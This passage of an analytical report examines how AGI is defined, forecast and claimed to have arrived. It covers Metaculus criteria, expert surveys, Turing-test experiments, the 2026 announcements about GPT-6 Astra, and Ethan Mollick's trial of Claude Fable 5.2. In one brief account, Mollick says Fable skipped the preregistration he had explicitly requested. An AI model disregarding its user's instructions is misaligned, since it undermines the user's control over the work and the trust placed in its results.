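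The case that eventually reached a jury, in a California federal court in April 2026, instead concerned Musk's accusation that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had donated money, and that Microsoft had helped. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* puts his early donations at $38 million. His lawyers argued that OpenAI had broken its obligations by turning to profit. Microsoft answered that OpenAI had assured it the partnership would not violate anyone else's rights.

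AGI still came up repeatedly. Musk testified that he had accepted the idea of a commercial arm with limited profits on the understanding that it would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a 2018 document that warned potential investors to think of their money as a donation, because it was hard to know what role money would play "in a post-AGI world". It also lists a May 2023 message in which Musk worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

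These documents help explain why a nonprofit might have wanted the clause. If its leaders expected AGI to transform the economy, they would not have wanted an investor's ordinary commercial rights to cover AGI. The leaders were less clear about how anyone would know that the transformation had begun.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the trial away from that question. According to The Information, she told the jurors that it was not "a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. The issue was whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity.

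After testimony ended in May, the jury had to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and whether Altman and others had unjustly enriched themselves, GeekWire reported. Musk was seeking up to $134 billion. The jurors could find for either side without deciding what AGI was or whether OpenAI had built it.

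## How forecasting questions and surveys define AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their AGI clause before anyone had to apply it, but forecasters have to define AGI because nobody can score a prediction of "AGI by 2030" without deciding what would make it true. Forecasting websites therefore attach resolution criteria to each question, which state when they will declare it answered. The criteria for the best-known AGI questions are lists of tests. Surveys of researchers usually describe AGI instead, and one research institute relies on a vote.

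### Four tests for a "weakly general" AI

Metaculus is a website where volunteers predict events and earn points for accuracy. An early version of its question on "weakly general" AI, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can do four things, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, the contest in which programs try to convince judges that they are human.
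- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the system has to work out that "it" means the trophy.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages. The training data may include no more than nine SAT exams.
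- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be integrated enough to explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game. This requirement excludes a bundle of four narrow programs.

The business professor Ethan Mollick believes that AI has passed three of the four tests, according to Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*. He credits GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which leaves only the Atari game. This is too generous. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3 scored well below 90% on Winogrande, the set that Metaculus gives as an example. Current models are far better at mathematics than most students, but a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than nine SAT exams,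 and developers rarely publish enough about their data to check this. GPT-4.5 passed its Turing test in five-minute conversations, a much easier test than the Loebner Prize.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the format of the 2018 final. Each of four judges questioned each program and a human rival for 25 minutes, and a program needed to fool half the judges to win silver. Even a perfect imitation could fail, because if every judge had to guess, the program would have only an 11/16 chance of fooling at least two of them. A program also has to hide some of its abilities, such as recalling the exact population of Norway, because few people could do the same. A judge could expose most commercial chatbots by asking for something their developers have trained them to refuse.

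The organisers of the Loebner Prize held the contest for the last time in 2019, without judges. Metaculus opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* in 2021, but closed the question about a month later and marked it "ambiguous". The broader AGI question remains open because it only requires a test of the same type, but someone would have to organise one.

The Atari test would be much cheaper to run, although a company that sells AI to businesses has little reason to run it. An examiner would also have to decide whether a written guide to the game in the training data counts as practice.

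Either a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developer is enough to resolve the early version of the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority, so a hard case would depend on their judgement even though the criteria look mechanical.

### The model Ferrari

Metaculus's second question, on the first "general" AI system, sets harder tests. According to a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, it drops the claim that a typical graduate could easily pass and requires only that at least some humans can do each item. The Turing test lasts two hours and allows images and audio, and judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants. The system must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues assembled in 2020. On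 interview-level problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, its first answer must be correct 90% of the time. Finally, it must control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.

Leading models passed 90% on the exam questions in 2024, and they now solve programming problems much harder than those in a job interview. The other two items, the Turing test and the robot task, depend on someone staging an event. Metaculus's administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed. One success is enough for either item, so a robot that failed many times before completing a kit would apparently still qualify.

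Some developers are at least testing their models on robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of a robotic arm, a real four-legged robot and simulated bodies to see whether the models' strengths carry over to the physical world. But building a scale-model Ferrari takes fine handwork over many steps, and a company could make a lot of money from robots without attempting it.

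None of the items takes more than a few days, so a system could pass all of them and still be unable to manage a project for three months. Manifold, a website where people bet with play money, has a market called *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* on whether the first system to pass will fall short of AGI. A handful of traders put the chance at 76%. The market's creator will settle it according to whether he feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

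### Moving dates

In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027. By July 2026 it had slipped 16 months to August 2028, even though AI had improved considerably, possibly because forecasters had realised how little interest there was in running the tests. The median for the harder question, about the first general AI system, was October 2032 at that point. By 26 October 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one.

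In the range around the first of these dates, the forecasters put a 25% chance on the event happening before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some of them may not have updated their predictions, but the figure could also make sense. Under the early criteria, the event happens on the day someone publicly describes the system, even if the judges only rule on it later. A weakly general AI could therefore already exist, even if no one has yet tested it on Montezuma's Revenge.

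Some forecasters may read only a question's title and give a date for their own idea of AGI, while others read the detailed criteria. In another Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. That market's own rule was that "industry experts" had to agree, and a second trader refused to bet because he considered such experts biased.

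### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It uses two descriptions of the point at which machines can do everything people do at work. The first is "high-level machine intelligence", which its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

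In the 2023 survey, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance that by 2116 they could do the same for every occupation. This 69-year gap is very odd, because an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do the tasks of every occupation, so full automation should be possible by the time the first milestone is reached. The need to coordinate the tasks in a job doesn't explain the gap, because coordinating them is also a task.

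*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, offers the explanation that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the definition requires only that machines "could be built", so it would be met in a world where every job could be automated but none had been. Respondents may still have been thinking about deployment, in which case they answered a different question from the one AI Impacts asked.

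The two descriptions also went to different people, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, so the 69-year gap doesn't mean that any one respondent was inconsistent. But both groups came from the same large pool of researchers, so chance differences between them are very unlikely to explain the gap. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of the sort of thing that benchmarks measure, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons, plumbers and priests.

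Part of the gap may come from the statistics. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 25% within 40. Her 50% date has to come from the analyst's curve, and another reasonable curve could move it by decades. A date like 2116 is therefore much less certain than it looks. Curve fitting can't explain the whole gap, though, because the dates for a 10% chance also differed, at 2027 and 2037.

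The latest survey, by AI Impacts, has a similar gap. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports a 50% date of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. AI Impacts is unsure why the dates are so far apart, but thinks differences in definition and wording contribute. It published the results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before GPT-5 existed. It invited nearly 20,000 people and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at conferences. The dates are best read as the views of academic researchers in late 2024.

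### AGI by majority

The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific predictions and later measures how accurate they were, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Its experts forecast agreement among most members of their own panel that AGI exists, and the institute has no list of tests for AGI.

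The panel members all vote on the institute's description of AGI, which requires AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that outperformed top lawyers, accountants and programmers would not qualify if it were only as good as an average social worker. It would not need to be able to do physical tasks such as washing dishes.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

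Because of that assumption, an expert who gave both median answers would see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and her date for a 50% chance would be later. The Metaculus medians don't depend on that assumption, so comparing them directly with 2050 understates the difference.

| What has to happen | How one would know | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| A "weakly general" system passes four tests | checklist | September 2027 |
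| A "general" system passes four harder tests, one with a robot | checklist | November 2030 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | description | 2042 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | description | 2098 |
| AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | panel vote | 2050, if before 2100 |

### Comparing checklists, descriptions and votes

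A system that did every office job better than leading professionals, but had no robot body and always admitted to being an AI, would fail both Metaculus questions. It also wouldn't meet either of AI Impacts' descriptions, because it couldn't repair a roof. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would probably still vote that AGI had arrived. If a second system built the model Ferrari, got through the two-hour conversation and passed both written tests, but forgot every customer by the next morning, Metaculus would have to declare that a general AI system existed. The panel would probably disagree.

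With a checklist, forecasters know in advance what will count, and two people who watch the same demonstration should usually reach the same answer. But its author has to guess years ahead which tests will still be meaningful and which contests will still exist. For example, the Loebner Prize ended before Metaculus opened the question that refers to it.

A description doesn't become outdated in this way, but people can read the same description and disagree about whether an AI system meets it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. While 22.3% of the researchers thought such a system already existed, another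 24.3% expected one within two years. They may have interpreted "wide range" differently.

A vote can give an answer despite such disagreement. In the Cybernews figures, a large majority held that AGI did not exist in October 2026. A vote, unlike a checklist, can also take account of evidence that nobody foresaw. However, the result depends on who votes. A panel with more employees of AI companies might conclude that AGI had arrived years before a panel with more academics did. A forecaster also has to predict both the technology and her colleagues' opinions of it. If she expected them to be stubborn, she would give a later date even if she did not expect slower progress in AI.

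### What remains after fixing the definition

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differences in definition explain some, but not all, of the disagreement over dates. They list eight definitions and distinguish three events that forecasters often confuse: a capability first exists, firms start using it, and society changes measurably as a result. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

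The choice of which people to compare AI with has a similar effect. Shane Legg's forecast of an even chance of minimal AGI by 2028 is compatible with the expert panel's forecast of 2050, because Legg means AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do, while the panel means AI that can do the work of top professionals.

Sarma and colleagues also think that the need for concrete criteria makes the dates forecast on sites like Metaculus too early, because a narrow target is easier to reach than general intelligence. This is plausible for the exam questions. The Loebner Prize and the model Ferrari could instead make the dates too late, because AI that most people would call general might exist for years before anyone ran the tests.

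The review itself mixes up two definitions. Its summary correctly gives the AI Impacts standard as machines that outperform people at every task. A later chapter attributes a much weaker standard to the same survey: machines that can carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical person. That standard comes from a different survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Language models drafted most of the review and its human authors checked it, but people make this mistake too. Anyone who relied on the later chapter would think researchers expected machines to match a typical person in most professions by 2047, when they had given that date for machines that outperform people at every task.

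The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey is therefore hard to classify as an effect of definition or of wording. The two definitions describe nearly the same event, yet rewording the question changed the answer by more than most real differences in definition would justify. Sarma and colleagues treat the gap as a sign of how much dates depend on definitions. They also report that changing how the survey asks for dates can move the result by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition.

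Experts also disagree about events that are easier to define than AGI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. Discussion may do little to reduce such disagreement. In an earlier tournament on existential risks, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the dangers of AI after months of structured debate.

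Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differing views on whether developers can reach AGI by enlarging and refining current systems or need a new idea. Respondents to the Cybernews poll were divided on the same question, even though they had all read the same definition. About 52% thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought that current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. Researchers who disagree on this question could accept the same definition and still expect AGI decades apart.

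## The claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived

More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that AGI already existed. A few researchers had defended that view in print since 2023, stating what they meant by AGI and why they thought language models met the standard. In September 2026 executives at OpenAI and Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, but they did not define the term or explain why they thought the standard had been met.

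### The argument that language models already qualify

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said they thought the chatbots of 2023 were already general. They compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and hard to use by today's standards, but its operators could program it for many kinds of calculation, which earlier machines did not allow. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected later AI to improve on ChatGPT as later computers improved on ENIAC.

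The argument is that the models are general in five ways. They cover a huge range of topics, perform many kinds of task, work with images and sound as well as text, and converse in dozens of languages. They can also learn a new task from a description or a few examples in the user's message. A user can ask for "equiantonyms", for example, and explain that these are opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". This last ability is the most important part of the argument because older systems could do only the tasks their engineers had planned for.

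Agüera y Arcas still held this view in September 2026. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. Predicting the next word of a physics lecture, for instance, takes some knowledge of physics. People are different, since someone who loses speech through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics or play chess.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim covers only tasks that people can pose and answer in words and whose results they can measure, which leaves out much of what a manager or a nurse does. They admitted that even on these tasks the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, dismissed their claim as one more in a long series of breathless statements about AGI.

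By February 2026 the models were much better. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to computer science, then argued in a Nature comment that AI already had human-level intelligence. They used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accepted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary and instead worked from clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

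Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence rather than a single test. They point out that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that the evidence builds up over time. Erika Johnson describes the three levels in an article for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues conclude that the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

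They also list things that general intelligence does not require:

- Perfection. People have false memories and biases, so a model's invented facts do not disqualify it.
- Fast learning. A chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a single year.
- A body. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.
- Autonomy. An oracle that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would still be intelligent.

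The chess example contradicts Chollet, who would call the faster learner more intelligent. Someone who accepts his definition will therefore reject this part of the argument, however well the models perform. Daniel Story, a reader of Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it a bias towards humans when critics ask for human abilities that involve movement.

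Their evidence also comes mostly from fairly short tasks. In spring 2026 Todd judged that AI was still worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, and at learning from more than about a week of experience. Leading models could not beat children at Pokémon, a video game that takes days to finish. Chen replies to such objections that no individual can do everything. This is a good answer when the missing skill is specialised, but a weaker one when nearly every adult has it.

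*Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related objection, that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to the seemingly equivalent "AGI". Many people now expect AGI to be able to replace workers, and an argument that models have general intelligence does not establish that they can do this.

### The Turing test

Chen and colleagues trace their approach to Alan Turing, who proposed an "imitation game" in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each of which tries to appear human. If interrogators cannot reliably identify the person, the machine passes. Turing thought we would then have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. The interrogator may ask about any subject, which makes the test very broad.

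Some recent experiments used a simpler version of the Turing test, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. GPT-4 was judged to be human 54% of the time in one such test. The original version is probably harder for a machine because the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a person.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party version with 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and analysed 1,023 games. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the Nature comment.) The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes before choosing which partner was human. Jones and Bergen told some models only to convince the interrogator that they were human. They gave others the same instruction and the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who used slang,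 usually wrote fewer than five words and did not know much about the world. They also included ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, to check that the interrogators could recognise a weak imitation.

| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without the persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without the persona | 36% |
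| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

Interrogators would pick a perfect imitation as the human about 50% of the time, because they would have to guess. They picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of cases, so its messages differed from the real person's. An interrogator who reversed every choice would have found the human 73% of the time. People evidently had a mistaken idea of what a human sounds like in a short online chat, and the persona fitted that idea better than the real humans did.

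The interrogators rarely tested expert ability. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre to see how their partners reacted, or used well-known tricks for making a model ignore its instructions. Ignorance was a good sign that a partner was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system seems, not intelligence directly. They doubt that superficial tricks explain the whole result, since the model had to seem more human than a real person each time. Still, they suggest longer tests with expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers.

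The experiment therefore supports Chen and colleagues' claim about adequate conversation, the lowest level of evidence, but it provides little evidence about whether GPT-4.5 could do a job.

### Intelligence and its imitation

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that no amount of such evidence could be enough. He compares the definition in the Nature comment to defining gold as a yellowish metal. Fool's gold is also yellowish, so a miner who uses that definition cannot show that he has found gold. Similarly, he argues, a definition based on performing tasks cannot distinguish real intelligence from an imitation. Feser thinks intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He regards skill at mathematics or science as a normal result of that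 capacity, not as intelligence itself.

Feser also claims to know from how AI works that it only imitates intelligence. We know that a stage magician's trick is not real magic, however convincing it looks, because it relies on sleight of hand. Feser says that computers likewise respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, and that more data would therefore improve the imitation without making it real intelligence.

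In a comment at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin argues more narrowly that intelligence cannot simply be a matter of behaviour. He imagines a gigantic table that lists a good reply to every possible conversation. A machine that only looked up replies in this table could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that anyone who infers intelligence from behaviour should also consider how the machine came about.

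He is right about the definition, but the table is less useful as a guide to actual machines, because it could never exist. With 30 characters to choose from, there are about 10^1,477 possible conversations of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A real machine that handles new conversations well must therefore do something other than look up whole replies. Maudlin answers that size does not matter, since language models are compact but unintelligent. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

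Feser's comparison with magic has a similar weakness. A magician knows how the trick works, but Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature comment, says that researchers have no detailed account of how language models' abilities emerged. Researchers do know that developers first train the models to predict the next word, but a simple goal can produce a complicated system. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares this training with evolution, whose goals are as simple as survival and reproduction, and argues that models can learn representations that cannot be reduced to their training goal. This does not prove that the models understand anything, but it does mean that a description of their training is not enough to rule out understanding.

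A reader of Feser's blog asked whether there was anything a computer would never be able to do because it lacked real intelligence. If not, a machine could meet a definition based on capability, such as Google DeepMind's levels, even if Feser were right that it understood nothing. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig similarly argue that if passing a test does not seem sufficient, critics should improve the test rather than add a rule about how the machine has to work.

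### How the executives announced AGI

In early 2026, the investment firm Sequoia defined AGI more loosely as "the ability to figure things out" and argued that AI agents could now do this, according to Briggs in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*. Its example was an agent that did a recruiter's search in 31 minutes. Sequoia conceded that agents still failed and sometimes confidently pursued the wrong approach. Its definition does not specify what a system must figure out or how often it must succeed, so it would be hard to show that any reasonably flexible program fell short.

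In March Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. R&D World describes his standard as modest. An AI agent would have to create an app that became popular and was worth a billion dollars, even if it then "kind of dies away". Huang put the odds that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia at 0%. Fortune (2026) noted that Google DeepMind had published its plan to measure ten cognitive faculties just days before Huang's claim.

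Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious that spring. He told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI existed. He expected AGI within a couple of years, and thought it would still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer.

He changed his mind with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. In an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, which the AGI Society quotes, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

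Three days later Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI" (The Next Web, 2026). Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, had built OpenAI's data centre there. The rest of Huang's post described the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained Astra. Both men profit when AI companies buy more computing power. They may still be right, but their financial interest is a reason to want evidence, and the number of chips used to train a model is not evidence of what it can do. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that investors were unmoved.

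Others quickly objected. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, promised to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Brockman's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". The dispute resembled the earlier one over Claude Opus 4.5, except that Dean Ball had referred to a definition.

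Brockman's spring description can serve as a rough standard for judging Astra, although he did not apply it that way. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores suggest that Astra cannot do "almost any" intellectual task that people do with a computer, although people might not score 100% on the same tests either.

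### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. The society began by acknowledging that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The tests it listed include Turing's game, Nilsson's employment test, the coffee test, Google DeepMind's levels and METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete.

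Besides its results on the ARC-AGI-3 games and the two computer tests, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a computer's command line, according to OpenAI. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with the help of tools. These results are impressive, but the tests have very different purposes and no common pass mark, so adding up the scores cannot settle whether Astra is AGI.

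The AGI Society could cite results on Turing's imitation game only from earlier GPT models, and these may not hold for Astra. Astra is far more capable than GPT-4.5, but it could do worse at the game if OpenAI had trained it to be more open about being an AI.

The society also relied on earlier models for the Lovelace test, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. To pass, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. This was a demanding condition when programmers wrote every rule by hand. The developers of a language model can rarely explain in detail why it wrote one sentence and not another, so a pass might now be better evidence of their ignorance than of the model's originality.

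Astra had no direct results for some other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. The society lists evaluations of its reasoning, computer use, browsing, programming, cybersecurity, science and professional work. None of these would show whether it could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen or do the physical jobs in Nilsson's employment test. A critic who thinks AGI doesn't need a body can ignore those gaps, but not the lack of a long trial in an ordinary office job.

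The AGI Society also warned against crediting one model with another's achievements. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. If "AGI" means a single general system, combining the two models' results cannot establish that Astra qualifies.

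### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

When Huang made his announcement, Gary Marcus complained that it came with "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. He pointed instead to ten tasks from a bet he had made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general. In shortened form, the tasks are:

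1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh and answer questions about the characters.
2. Read a new novel and answer similar questions, going beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
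6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write fiction and non-fiction books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no help.
8. Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, with little or no help.
9. Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no help.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

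If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel that both men accept will decide, and may take months. Ten separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to each task at a reasonable cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The panel may also count a task that AI could clearly do but that no company has bothered to attempt. This avoids the problem with the Metaculus questions, which can remain open just because nobody stages a test.

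A system that could do everything on the list except tasks 7, 8 and 9 would score seven and fail. To pass, it would have to write prize-worthy books, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay or make a Nobel-worthy discovery, and hardly any human can do even one of these. One reader of the bet said that these tasks came close to superintelligence, and Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts in that direction. Marcus had also helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

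The accusation is partly unfair. The bet is ten months older than that definition and nearly two years older than Astra, so Marcus did not invent harder tasks when a better model appeared. But a system could fail the bet's tasks and still match an ordinary person, so the bet is a poor test for anyone who uses "AGI" to mean human-level AI.

Astra's results are relevant to some of the tasks but do not settle whether it can do them. It learned the small ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, but task 4 covers almost any video game, including long ones with elaborate worlds. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to task 10, but that task requires success on all 20 papers in a sample from different areas of mathematics. Marcus had predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

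### Ethan Mollick's trial of Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick tried a more informal approach with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He noted that the definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

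Fable did some of his tasks extremely well. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few lights into a games console, though he could find no public instructions for it. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights and the knob, and wrote six games that worked first time.

He also told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would alert equipment sellers to upcoming park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of his MBA students. But he stopped before the launch because he feared that customers would pay for a poor service, so the trial did not test whether Fable could run the business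 it had planned.

Fable's weaknesses in other projects were mostly in judgement. Mollick asked it for an enjoyable online version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first attempt was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick complained.

A research project went wrong in a similar way. Fable chose its own question and estimated that company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the design was clever and better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Fable also hadn't registered its plans in advance, although Mollick had asked it to, and no human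 had fully checked the results.

Mollick judged Fable to be "almost" AGI, or what he calls "Jagged AGI". This is one experienced user's opinion, based on tasks he chose himself, with no blind grading and no experts doing the same work for comparison. His account is still informative because it describes a kind of failure that many benchmarks miss. Benchmarks usually supply a clear goal, but Mollick often had to correct Fable about what a good result would be.

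### Verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

In spring 2026 Todd compared the latest models with four prominent definitions of AGI, from Google DeepMind, Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and concluded that the models met none of them. Astra is considerably better than those models, so his conclusions may not apply to it. The table lists Astra's status under the main definitions. "Untested" means that nobody appears to have published the result the definition requires.

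| Definition or test | Is Astra AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: broad competence at information tasks | yes | they already counted the chatbots of 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues: accumulated evidence of breadth and depth | yes | they already counted models older than Astra |
| Turing's imitation game | untested | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | untested | no standard set of tasks exists |
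| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | untested | the latest published score is GPT-5's 57% |
| Legg's minimal AGI | not yet, in Legg's opinion | he called it premature to declare AGI |
| ARC Prize: learning any skill as efficiently as a person | not shown | Astra has matched people only at small games |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | not shown | the reported tests cover only part of that work |
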